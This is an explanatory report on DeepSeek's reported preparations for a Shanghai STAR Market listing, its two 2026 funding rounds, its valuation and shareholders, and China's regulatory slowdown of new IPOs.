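# DeepSeek's possible IPO and China's slowdown in new listings

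## DeepSeek, China's stock markets and the securities regulator

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2026 it took money from outside investors for the first time. Since July of that year, press reports have described preparations for an initial public offering (IPO) in Shanghai, which would be the company's first sale of shares to the public. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator of share sales and stock markets, slowed new listings in the second half of 2026.

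Most of what the press has reported about the listing plan comes from unnamed sources. DeepSeek had not publicly responded to the funding and IPO reports as of 10 September, when 刘 (2026) reviewed them in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Information about DeepSeek's models and prices is more reliable because the company publishes it itself.

### From hedge fund to AI developer

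Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, studied engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. In 2016 he and two classmates founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses software to find and place its trades. The work required a lot of computing, and by 2021 Liang was also buying Nvidia graphics processors, the chips most developers use to train AI models, for a separate AI project. He reportedly had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research unit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. That July the unit became a separate company, DeepSeek.

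Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek until it released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with mathematics and programming. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell by more than a sixth in one day, as investors wondered whether good models needed as many chips as they had assumed.

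DeepSeek managed this with hardly any advertising. An interviewee in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026), an article for the technology site Leiphone, said that its rival Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, at times spent more than 100 million yuan a month on promotion in late 2024. Many of the users this attracted collected their free credits and left. Moonshot released a new model on the same day as R1, but it drew almost no attention.

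R1 spread quickly partly because DeepSeek gave it away. The company publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the licence permits commercial use. DeepSeek keeps its training data private. In May 2026, during the first funding round, Liang promised to keep developing open models, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek*, a Chinese news feed. The policy has a drawback for future shareholders, because any cloud company can sell access to a DeepSeek model without paying DeepSeek.

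DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its current generation of models, on 24 April 2026, in a large version (Pro) and a small one (Flash). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, and the programmer Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought it was the largest open-weight model yet. It uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step sends each piece of text to a few of the network's many sub-networks. Running costs therefore depend much more on the active parameters than on the total.

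V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September with a new architecture. According to DeepSeek (2026), it has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it processes input and 16 billion when it generates output, and it outperforms the much larger V4-Pro. Since 14 September the company has answered requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, and it intends to do so until a V4.1-Pro is ready. The latest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, is an update of 17 October. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports the company's claim that the update scores better on tests, works faster and gives shorter answers. DeepSeek's own list of releases, which runs to 13 November, does not include a V4.1-Pro, so the company has no current large model on offer ahead of its possible IPO.

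DeepSeek no longer leads the open-weight field either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. The model that Raschka put 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek competes mainly on price. In September it gave developers a 60 percent price cut on input that its system had already processed and stored, 刘 reported. In the week after DeepSeek's October update, its V4.1-Flash-1017 was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

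DeepSeek's business is young. The company charges developers by the amount of text its models process, and it offers consumers a chatbot. The chatbot app had about 130 million monthly users in March 2026, behind ByteDance's Doubao with 340 million and Alibaba's Qwen with 170 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile reported by DoNews. In August DeepSeek launched DeepSeek Harness, a program for setting up AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Harness had 1.54 million daily users by 4 November. The company did not put Harness, the website, the app and the developer platform into one product department until October.

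At a closed meeting with investors in May, 李 writes, Liang dismissed the consumer traffic that DeepSeek could have chased in 2025 as small sesame seeds. He regards consumer and business products as by-products of the research towards AGI, and he said that DeepSeek should not try to capture every part of the commercial value that AI will create. Private investors who know him can accept that, but it is much less clear whether buyers on a stock exchange would.

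### Why a self-funded company took outside money

Lazarus (2026) recounts in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that Liang spent years refusing outside investors. Venture capital firms were also reluctant at first, doubting in 2023 that they could soon sell their stakes at a profit. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek instead. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan in a first round that closed in June 2026, and about 100 billion yuan (more than $14 billion) in a second that autumn.

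Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, thinks DeepSeek did not really need the money, since High-Flyer could pay for years of research. Liang's investment of 20 billion yuan in the first round supports this. But the roughly $10 billion that High-Flyer managed at the end of 2025 belonged to the fund's investors, and the firm itself earns fees and a share of the gains. DeepSeek's second round alone raised more than that $10 billion. Liang could afford research on the scale of 2023, but probably not what DeepSeek now plans.

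In September, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and meant to build one with 8 trillion, five times the size of V4-Pro, according to a second-hand report on *#DeepSeek 新聞*, the DeepSeek page of the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Press reports that month also described a planned data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips.

Training agents adds to costs because they learn by repeatedly attempting tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. DeepSeek uses about 3 million sandboxes a day, according to a September paper from the company that was also covered by 鉅亨網. Serving customers also requires chips, and falling prices mean each request brings in less money to pay for them.

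Staff are the other reason, and some reports treat them as the main one. Gordon writes that rival start-ups had offered DeepSeek's researchers stock options and the prospect of a high valuation. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today, so it is worth something only if the shares rise in value. While DeepSeek had no outside investors, nobody had put a price on its shares, so employees could hardly compare them with a competitor's offer. A funding round sets that price. The company is also growing fast for its size. In September the head of the Harness team advertised about 150 engineering jobs, and one outside estimate puts the company's workforce at around 400.

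### What an IPO changes

In a private funding round, a company negotiates a price with a limited number of investors, and the deal can include special conditions, such as shares without votes. The company shows its accounts to those investors and doesn't have to show them to anyone else. The investors' shares are hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange, so a seller has to find a buyer privately.

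In an IPO, a company sells new shares to the public at a single offer price. It first publishes a prospectus, which sets out its audited accounts, owners, main customers and risks. Suppose a company with 900 million shares sells 100 million new ones at 10 yuan each. It receives 1 billion yuan, less fees, and never has to pay it back. Its earlier owners now hold 90 percent of the company, which is worth 10 billion yuan at the offer price. Once trading starts, investors buy and sell the shares among themselves, and the company receives nothing from those trades. It can sell more new shares later.

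A listing lets early investors sell their shares at a public price, usually after a lock-up period during which they have agreed or are obliged to hold them. The same applies to employees with shares or options. A listing therefore does more to keep staff than a funding round can, because employees can sell their shares on an exchange instead of having only a private valuation of what they might fetch.

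A listing would let the public own part of DeepSeek, at the risk of paying too much for the shares. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, listed in November 2026, and within a week its shares had fallen below the offer price, 鉅亨網 reported. DeepSeek would also have to publicly disclose its revenue, its profits or losses and its dealings with its founder's other firm, and keep reporting for as long as its shares traded.

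Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a graduate school of international affairs in Singapore, argues in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* (2026) that going public in China also signals official as well as investor confidence in an AI company. This helps the company win large customers and sell to government bodies. The argument depends on the state having a real say in which companies list, as it does in China.

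### Where a Chinese technology company can list

Mainland China has three stock exchanges. The two large ones, in Shanghai and Shenzhen, each have a main board for established companies and a second board for younger, faster-growing ones. Shenzhen's second board is ChiNext, and Shanghai's is the STAR Market, which opened in 2019 for technology companies and admits some that make no profit. The third exchange, in Beijing, opened in 2021 and is for smaller firms. Hong Kong has its own exchange and securities regulator.

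Where DeepSeek lists will determine who can buy its shares. A mainland listing would reach domestic investors, including millions of small ones, but foreign funds would have only limited access. In Hong Kong the investors are international, and mainland money is harder to raise. According to Gordon, companies that count as national champions, either because they dominate their field or because they replace foreign technology restricted by American export controls, have recently tended to list on the mainland first. Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, did so in December 2025, and the memory-chip maker CXMT raised $8 billion on the STAR Market in July 2026. Two developers of language models, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot reportedly intends to do the same.

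DeepSeek has reportedly chosen the STAR Market. The company makes models rather than chips, but it fits the national-champion description fairly well. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend processors, a domestic substitute for Nvidia's. The state is also a shareholder, through a national investment fund that joined the first round. Investors with government links took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 annually before 2018, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook that Lazarus cites.

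On the mainland, the exchange and the CSRC share the work under what China calls a registration-based system. The exchange reviews a company's application and questions the company about it. The CSRC then decides whether to register the offering, and the company cannot sell its shares without that registration. Because the CSRC also supervises the exchanges and the investment banks that prepare companies for listing, it can affect the pace of listings long before it receives an application. A mainland company also needs the CSRC's approval before listing in Hong Kong, which Chinese regulators treat as an overseas listing. Gordon warns that this approval may be hard to get for firms in strategic technologies.

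DeepSeek therefore needs clearance from the CSRC wherever it lists. It has more money than almost any previous applicant, and a state fund is among its owners. But it wants to start the listing process while the regulator is making other AI and chip companies wait, and it is unclear whether its money and official favour will allow it to list before the regulator lets the others proceed.

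## What DeepSeek is reported to have done towards a listing

Between July and October 2026, press reports based on unnamed sources said DeepSeek was preparing its accounts, hiring an investment bank and choosing a finance chief. The reports differ on whether DeepSeek wants to formally apply to list by the end of 2026 or only to start the process by then, which could be a much smaller step.

### The first reports, in July

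Bloomberg reported on 14 July that DeepSeek had begun preparing to list in mainland China. People familiar with the matter said the company intended to apply in 2026 so that its shares could start trading in 2027. One of them said DeepSeek was talking to accountants and investment banks, according to now財經's *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市*, a summary on a Hong Kong broadcaster's finance site.

Another summary, *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, gives more precise dates. It says DeepSeek hoped to finish its financial statements by the end of December and to apply at the end of the year or in early 2027. It also says the company was already working with an accounting firm, whereas now財經 mentions only talks.

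A company cannot apply without those statements. If the accountants finish at the end of December, DeepSeek will have at most a few days to apply in 2026, so early 2027 was always the likelier date. In *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*, written for the technology site The Next Web, Dina (2026) pointed out that the December deadline came from only one person and that nobody had confirmed which exchange DeepSeek would use. Bloomberg's sources warned that the timing could change and that the outcome would depend on the market and on DeepSeek's results. None of these accounts of the Bloomberg report includes a comment from DeepSeek.

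On the same day, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information, an American technology news site, that DeepSeek was planning a possible offering in Shanghai in 2027. Their account supports Bloomberg's on the year and adds the city. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

Later that month DeepSeek paused its second funding round after remarks Liang had made to investors leaked and spread online. The company still appeared to be preparing a listing and might apply before the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round*. The article attributes this claim to people familiar with the matter, but its wording is very close to Bloomberg's, so the claim may not be based on new reporting. If it is, it suggests DeepSeek was willing to continue with the listing while its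 private fundraising was on hold.

### CITIC Securities and the STAR Market

Reuters reported on 9 September, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, one of China's largest investment banks, to prepare an IPO on the STAR Market. The sources said the company aimed to begin the process in 2026. It had not decided when to sell the shares, how much to raise or at what valuation. Neither DeepSeek nor CITIC immediately responded to requests for comment, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026).

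Chinese financial sites carried the story widely within hours, but most of them copied it, so there were far more articles that afternoon than people who had talked to a reporter. 金融界 took *新股消息* (2026), for example, from another news service, which had taken it from an account on the messaging app WeChat. The facts in it match those from Reuters.

Two Chinese newsrooms made their own enquiries. An unnamed source told the 21st Century Business Herald that the news was true and that CITIC had begun due diligence, in which a bank examines a company's books, contracts and ownership before agreeing to vouch for it. But DeepSeek and CITIC had not yet signed a formal agreement for pre-listing tutoring, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026), which relayed the Herald's report. During tutoring, which comes before the application, the bank prepares the company for being publicly listed.

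The other newsroom was Tencent Tech, owned by the internet company Tencent. People close to DeepSeek's dealings with the capital markets told it that DeepSeek had approached several leading brokers about tutoring, including CITIC. 华尔街见闻 republished the article as *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026), whose headline says that CITIC "may" be the tutoring institution. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek's first funding round, so its journalists may have unusually good access to people who know about the listing, but some of those people may also benefit if the listing succeeds.

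These accounts are consistent if DeepSeek talked to several banks, chose CITIC and let it start work before the paperwork was complete. That makes the hiring the best-supported of the reported steps. Without a signed tutoring agreement, DeepSeek could still have added a second bank or, less probably, replaced CITIC.

The September coverage also gave a reason why DeepSeek might want to list soon. An unnamed source said in 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) that Liang hoped to use money from an IPO to pay for stronger incentives for key employees and researchers. The article names three people whom DeepSeek had lost to larger companies. Luo Fuli, a core contributor to the V3 model, went to Xiaomi, reportedly for a salary of about 10 million yuan a year. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, joined ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of the company's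 first large model, moved to Tencent, which is now also a shareholder in DeepSeek.

### A first finance chief

On 14 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to appoint Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer. Yan is a partner at GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. Reuters cited two people with knowledge of the matter who were not authorised to speak publicly. DeepSeek and Hillhouse did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and Reuters could not immediately reach Yan.

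DeepSeek "plans to hire" Yan as CFO, according to the text of an AsiaOne reprint, *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026), although the headline presents the hiring as done. Neither the company nor Yan had confirmed the appointment.

Yan's appointment as finance chief would make sense for a company that intends to list, but it is weaker evidence of a listing than the hiring of CITIC, because a company that has just raised a great deal of private money needs a finance chief whether or not it goes public. A finance chief normally talks to investors and oversees the financial controls and disclosures that a listing requires. Yan, who was born in 1991, has worked on the investors' side of such deals. The Chinese venture capital publication Zero2IPO names MiniMax, which went public in January, among Yan's main investments. Hillhouse has no stake in DeepSeek.

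Press reports give different figures for DeepSeek's revenue. In July, The Information's sources put its annualised revenue (sales over a recent short period, scaled up to a full year) at $400 million to $500 million and attributed it to sales of cloud-based access to its models. The Tencent Tech article repeats earlier press reports that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

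The lower of The Information's figures works out at roughly 225 million yuan a month. Two months at that rate would produce 450 million yuan, almost the whole of the seven-month total. Both figures can be right only if sales rose very steeply shortly before July, which is possible because DeepSeek released the preview of V4 in late April. Otherwise, at least one figure is wrong, or revenue was counted differently for each. The accounts that DeepSeek is reportedly preparing would resolve the discrepancy, and a prospectus would make them public.

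### The October reports

By October the press was mostly writing about the funding round, and the target for the listing had become vaguer. The American Bazaar's *DeepSeek targets $12 billion funding round* (2026), published on 6 October, describes a potential IPO in 2027 and reports that DeepSeek had not finalised the timing or valuation. On CITIC, it refers only to earlier reports.

On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had completed its second funding round and was speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing early in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), a short summary of the Journal's report, does not give the number of sources or any response from DeepSeek.

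A listing early in 2027 would be very fast. DeepSeek had not begun tutoring on 9 September. To have its shares trading by, say, the end of March, it would have to complete the tutoring, apply, answer the exchange's questions, register with the CSRC and sell the shares in less than seven months. The Journal's sources may have expected special treatment for DeepSeek, or they may have meant the application rather than the first day of trading. Bloomberg's sources expected the application at about that time.

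The Journal's report appears to be the latest with its own sources. TechNode's summary of it does not repeat the aim of starting by the end of 2026, and neither does The American Bazaar's article. The evidence for that aim is therefore still what people told Bloomberg in July and Reuters and the Herald in September.

The three mainland exchanges had accepted only six new IPO applications since July, compared with 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026), published on 5 November. DeepSeek's reported plan dates from before most of this slowdown was visible, and no source has publicly explained how the company has adjusted it.

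Regulators have also begun to worry that some humanoid robot makers' revenue from state-backed projects may not reflect real demand, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). DeepSeek is reportedly linked to that industry as an investor. One of its funds put about 141 million yuan into the IPO of the robot maker Unitree, according to 金融界, and Unitree's shares soared after the listing and then fell sharply. None of the reports on DeepSeek's own listing mentions a regulator questioning its customers or revenue.

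### What "starting the process" could mean

A mainland listing has two possible official starting points. The first is the tutoring filing, in which the investment bank notifies the local office of the CSRC that it has begun preparing the company. The second is the formal application to the exchange. The bank normally has to make the tutoring filing before the company can apply, according to *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (杨, 2026), a DoNews report on the CITIC news. Months can separate the two, so a company that "starts" in December with a tutoring filing is much further from listing than one that applies in December.

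Bloomberg's sources said in July that DeepSeek would submit its formal listing application at the end of 2026 or soon afterwards, once the accounts were ready.

Reuters, citing sources, reported in September that DeepSeek aimed to begin the IPO process in 2026, and the Herald used much the same phrase. This looser wording could refer to either starting point. The tutoring filing is the more convincing reading, because a company that has just hired its bank and has not begun tutoring would naturally think of that filing as the beginning.

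Tencent Tech used the stronger meaning, reporting that DeepSeek expects to submit its application papers within the year. It attributed this to two people familiar with the matter cited by foreign media, almost certainly the two who spoke to Reuters. Tencent Tech's own sources discussed DeepSeek's contacts with brokers but gave no date for an application. Its version is therefore probably a loose paraphrase of Reuters, and it adds little evidence that DeepSeek will apply in 2026.

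As of early December, CITIC could still make a tutoring filing before the end of the month, and DeepSeek would then meet the aim Reuters reported. A formal application in December would require CITIC to have completed the tutoring without the public noticing. If the tutoring filing comes in December, the application will probably follow well into 2027, later than Bloomberg's sources expected, and the shares will not be able to start trading early that year.

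### What is on the public record

There is no known public trace of a DeepSeek listing. One would most likely appear on the website of the CSRC's office in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou. A reporter from the 21st Century Business Herald found no entry for DeepSeek there, according to the newspaper's *消息人士：DeepSeek已启动科创板上市筹备* (2026), published on 10 September.

No tutoring filing has been reported since then. The press would almost certainly have covered one quickly, given how much attention one unconfirmed report about CITIC attracted. Still, the lack of coverage is weaker evidence than a new check of the register would be, and the Herald's check is now almost three months old.

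DeepSeek would also have to become a joint-stock company, whose capital is divided into shares of equal value, before it could sell shares to the public. Its name would then include 股份 ("shares") just before the ending 有限公司 ("limited company"). The Herald's article gives the company's full name as 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司, without 股份, so DeepSeek had apparently not converted by 10 September. No later report of a conversion has emerged.

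DeepSeek has issued no known statement about a listing. It did not immediately respond to separate questions from Reuters about CITIC and Yan, and it has not publicly denied either report.

Everything else comes from unnamed sources, and some of it is better supported than the rest. Two people told Reuters about the hiring of CITIC, which the Herald confirmed separately. Two people described the plan to appoint Yan, but only to Reuters. The only source for the end-of-December deadline for the accounts is one person who spoke in July. CITIC is the only party directly involved whose reply is on record. When Tencent Tech asked about the listing in September, the bank said it had no response for the time being.

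## The second funding round: money, valuation and shareholders

According to press reports, DeepSeek's second funding round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, roughly twice as much as the first. The company has not confirmed that figure, but the official company register, updated in November, lists the new shareholders and the size of their stake. These entries are consistent with a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new investment.

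### The first round, in June

DeepSeek began looking for outside money in April 2026, and investors competed hard to invest. One investor paid a supposed go-between 5 million yuan for a meeting with Liang, went to Hangzhou three times without seeing him and then got the money back, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). Intermediaries on social media offered stakes of unclear origin for upfront fees of up to 17 percent.

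The round closed on 16 June at about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in some 20 billion himself, so outsiders supplied only about 31 billion. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith paid roughly 3 billion each. Two smaller firms, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang Capital, paid about 1.5 billion each, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund paid about 1 billion.

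Most of them invested through a limited partnership that Liang manages, which holds the DeepSeek shares for them. They have no votes in DeepSeek and agreed not to sell for five years, according to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In return, they can see some of the company's financial information and have priority in later rounds. Only the national fund invested directly, with votes and no lock-up.

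Reports disagree about the valuation, partly because some give a pre-money figure and others a post-money one. The pre-money valuation is what the company and its investors agree it is worth before the new money comes in, and the post-money valuation adds that money. 动察Beating puts the pre-money valuation at about 350 billion yuan, or 367.5 billion with a new pool of employee share options, which would make the post-money valuation about 418.5 billion. Reuters' sources expected a post-money valuation of 350 to 400 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion from Tencent, CATL* (2026).

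The June investors' gain on paper depends on what DeepSeek was worth after their money arrived. The second round's starting price of 500 billion yuan is a rise of about 20 percent if the company was worth 418.5 billion then, or more than 40 percent if it was worth 350 billion.

### The July pause and the growing target

DeepSeek started a second funding round within weeks. 动察Beating puts the original target at 10 billion yuan or more, while most other accounts give 50 billion yuan as the starting figure. In July the valuation under discussion was at least 480 billion yuan, or $71 billion.

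Late that month, DeepSeek told some prospective investors orally that they would not be signing on the expected date, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Benzinga's *DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026). Posts had spread online in which Liang supposedly told investors that China still trailed the United States in advanced AI and relied on Nvidia's chips. Such remarks would be awkward from the head of a company that many Chinese see as proof that American export controls have failed. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the publicity caused the pause.

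The pause cannot have lasted much more than a month. By 27 August, several people involved in the deal were saying the round was nearly finished, at 50 billion yuan and a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, according to the business magazine Caijing's *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (2026). The target was still 50 billion yuan when The Information reported on the round on 24 September, according to 杨's (2026) summary for DoNews, *曝 DeepSeek 确定 75 亿美元第二轮融资*.

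It then doubled in under three weeks. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 6 October that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan and that signed term sheets (preliminary agreements) pointed to almost 100 billion. A week later, an investor in one of the participating funds broadly confirmed the figure of about 100 billion in 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化* (2026), but warned that the deal was still changing. DeepSeek's press office declined to comment.

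On 22 October, Bloomberg reported that the round was complete. Reuters' two sources still expected it that day to close within days, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The Information published the final figure of 105.5 billion yuan on 30 October.

The 480 billion and 500 billion valuations don't really conflict. The lower figure was a minimum from July, before the pause, and Benzinga does not specify whether it was pre-money or post-money. Reports from late August onwards agree on 500 billion pre-money.

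### What the November records add

Since the contracts are private, the company register is the best evidence of what DeepSeek sold. It lists each company's registered capital, a nominal sum that owners divide in proportion to their stakes, but not the price they paid.

DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, according to the technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), which looked it up in the official register. The increase of 3.471 million is 17.43 percent of the new total. This can be compared with the press figures, because investors' share of a company is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation:

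105.5 ÷ (500 + 105.5) = 105.5 ÷ 605.5 = 17.42 percent

The match is very close, but by itself it only confirms the ratio between the money raised and the valuation. About 101 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 480 billion would produce the same percentage. Tencent's investment helps establish the actual amounts. Nearly all the new shares went to a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent owns 9.5653 percent of Chengyan, so it acquired 1.65 percent of DeepSeek in this round. If it paid the 10 billion yuan reported in the press, DeepSeek was worth 605.5 billion after the round and 500 billion before it.

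Many reports, including Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), give a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan instead. At that valuation, 105.5 billion yuan would have bought only 17.1 percent. The discrepancy may be a typo, since the two valuations differ by one digit in Chinese reports, which write them as 6,055 and 6,155 units of 100 million yuan. Or the higher figure may include shares promised to employees that are not yet part of the registered capital.

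Chengyan took in 31 new partners in November. The register gives each partner's percentage, which can be converted into an approximate sum using Tencent's 10 billion yuan investment. The table lists the six largest second-round investors, counting CATL's three funds as one, and four others that had also invested in June. The June sums come from press reports.

| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Share of DeepSeek bought in second round |
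|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 1.65% |
| CATL's funds | 5 | 10 | 1.65% |
| China Mobile | none | 8 | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | none | 8 | 1.32% |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 | 1.24% |
| Fund linked to China Life | none | 5 | 0.83% |
| Loyal Valley | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.58% |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.58% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 | 0.57% |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 | 0.41% |

China Telecom, the food-delivery company Meituan, the phone maker vivo and the appliance maker Midea each invested about 3 billion yuan. The chip designer GigaDevice invested about 1.5 billion directly, and Shixi Capital, an investment firm linked to it, invested about 3.5 billion. Their combined total matches the 5 billion Caijing had expected from Shixi in August, which lends some support to Caijing's sources. JD.com invested in June but is not among the 31 partners.

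CITIC Securities, the bank reportedly preparing the IPO, is on the list through an investment subsidiary, so it would gain from a successful listing as both an adviser and a shareholder.

Many more investors put money in indirectly, through the 31 named investors. Monolith's fund alone has money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and the mining company Zijin, according to 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). DeepSeek vetted indirect investors too, and turned down at least one that several funds had wanted to bring in.

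None of this weakens Liang's control. Investors in Chengyan have no votes in DeepSeek, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), a report for a Hangzhou news site. Liang owns 99 percent of Chengyan's managing partner, a company whose share of Chengyan fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent when the investors joined. But in a limited partnership, the managing partner makes the decisions however little it has invested. The same company manages the partnership that DeepSeek used in June, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026).

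Liang's financial stake shrank in the second round. A July commentary, *DeepSeek的悖论* (舒书, 2026), put it at 84.29 percent after the first round. New shares equal to 17.43 percent of the enlarged company would reduce that to 69.6 percent, but IT之家 reports an estimate of 67.42 percent. Perhaps Liang also gave up some shares, for example to employees, or the 84.29 and 67.42 percent estimates count indirect holdings differently. 动察Beating's October figure of more than 75 percent looks too high.

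### How much belongs to the state

State investors provided about 27 percent of the money in the second round, up from 2 percent in the first, according to The Information's report as summarised in DoNews' *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The whole round bought 17.43 percent of DeepSeek, so the state investors' share of the money bought about 4.7 percent of the company. Including the national AI fund's small stake from June, state investors own just under 5 percent.

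The register is broadly consistent with the 27 percent figure. China Mobile, China Telecom, a fund linked to the insurer China Life, CITIC Securities and two vehicles connected to the investment bank CICC together hold 24.9 percent of Chengyan. A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC, which has large state shareholders, brings the total to 26.5 percent.

The rest may have come from the national AI fund. Chengyan received almost all the new registered capital. The remainder, about 0.16 percent of DeepSeek, must have gone to another shareholder and was worth some 980 million yuan at the second round's price. The national fund already held shares directly and was considering a further investment in August, according to Caijing. 郑 gives the same sum for the fund's first investment. If the fund was the buyer, the state's share of the round was 27.1 percent. No report has named the buyer, so this is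 a guess, though the numbers fit well.

State companies that invested through Chengyan have no votes, like everyone else who did so. 科创板日报 reported that one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing that way. The government therefore has very little power over DeepSeek as a shareholder. It has far more power as the regulator of share sales and possibly as a customer, since some of the new shareholders may also buy from DeepSeek.

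### Why DeepSeek doubled the round

According to The Information, DeepSeek sought more money because the price of Nvidia's high-end chips kept rising and because it wanted protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. If it needed tens of billions of yuan more partly because Nvidia chips had become more expensive, it still relies on them, much as the leaked remarks suggested.

A company can protect itself against a bubble by raising money while investors are still eager. If AI valuations fall in 2027, one that already has its cash can continue its research without having to raise money at a lower valuation, which would mean selling a larger stake for the same sum. DeepSeek sold more shares to get this protection. If it had raised 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, its existing owners would have given up 9.1 percent of the company instead of 17.4 percent.

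Investor demand made the increase possible. An investment banker quoted by 科创板日报 in October said that many investors had missed the first round, so DeepSeek let more of them in at the same price. DeepSeek could probably have raised the price instead, so it seems to have cared more about the amount of cash, or about having these particular shareholders, than about getting the highest valuation. Caijing's sources said Liang preferred industrial companies that could help DeepSeek, and one state fund seeking a place had to write a paragraph on what it could offer.

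In September Liang told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, or about 6.7 billion yuan, according to The Information. The second-round valuation was therefore already high, at about 90 times annualised revenue.

### Whether the money makes a listing less urgent

The same banker expected the extra cash to pay for longer research and lead to fewer later funding rounds. By that reasoning, DeepSeek could wait out the regulator's slowdown and list when conditions improve.

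How long DeepSeek could wait depends on its spending, which is growing fast. It spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, including rented servers and purchased chips, in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025, according to press figures repeated by Caijing. At that rate, about 19 billion yuan a year, the 156.5 billion raised in the two rounds would last about eight years, leaving aside revenue and other costs. If infrastructure spending rose fivefold, the money would last about 20 months.

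A fivefold rise is conceivable, given the planned data centre in Inner Mongolia. But Huawei can at first supply only about a tenth of the chips planned for the centre, according to 动察Beating, so DeepSeek may not be able to spend the money that quickly. It should last through 2027, and probably 2028, without raising more.

Some evidence suggests that the new shareholders want a listing sooner. Caijing wrote that first-round investors were content just to get a stake, while second-round investors asked more about how they would exit. One participant told the magazine that the new investors' lock-up might be three years instead of five because the listing was moving faster, and that first-round investors were negotiating changes to their own terms.

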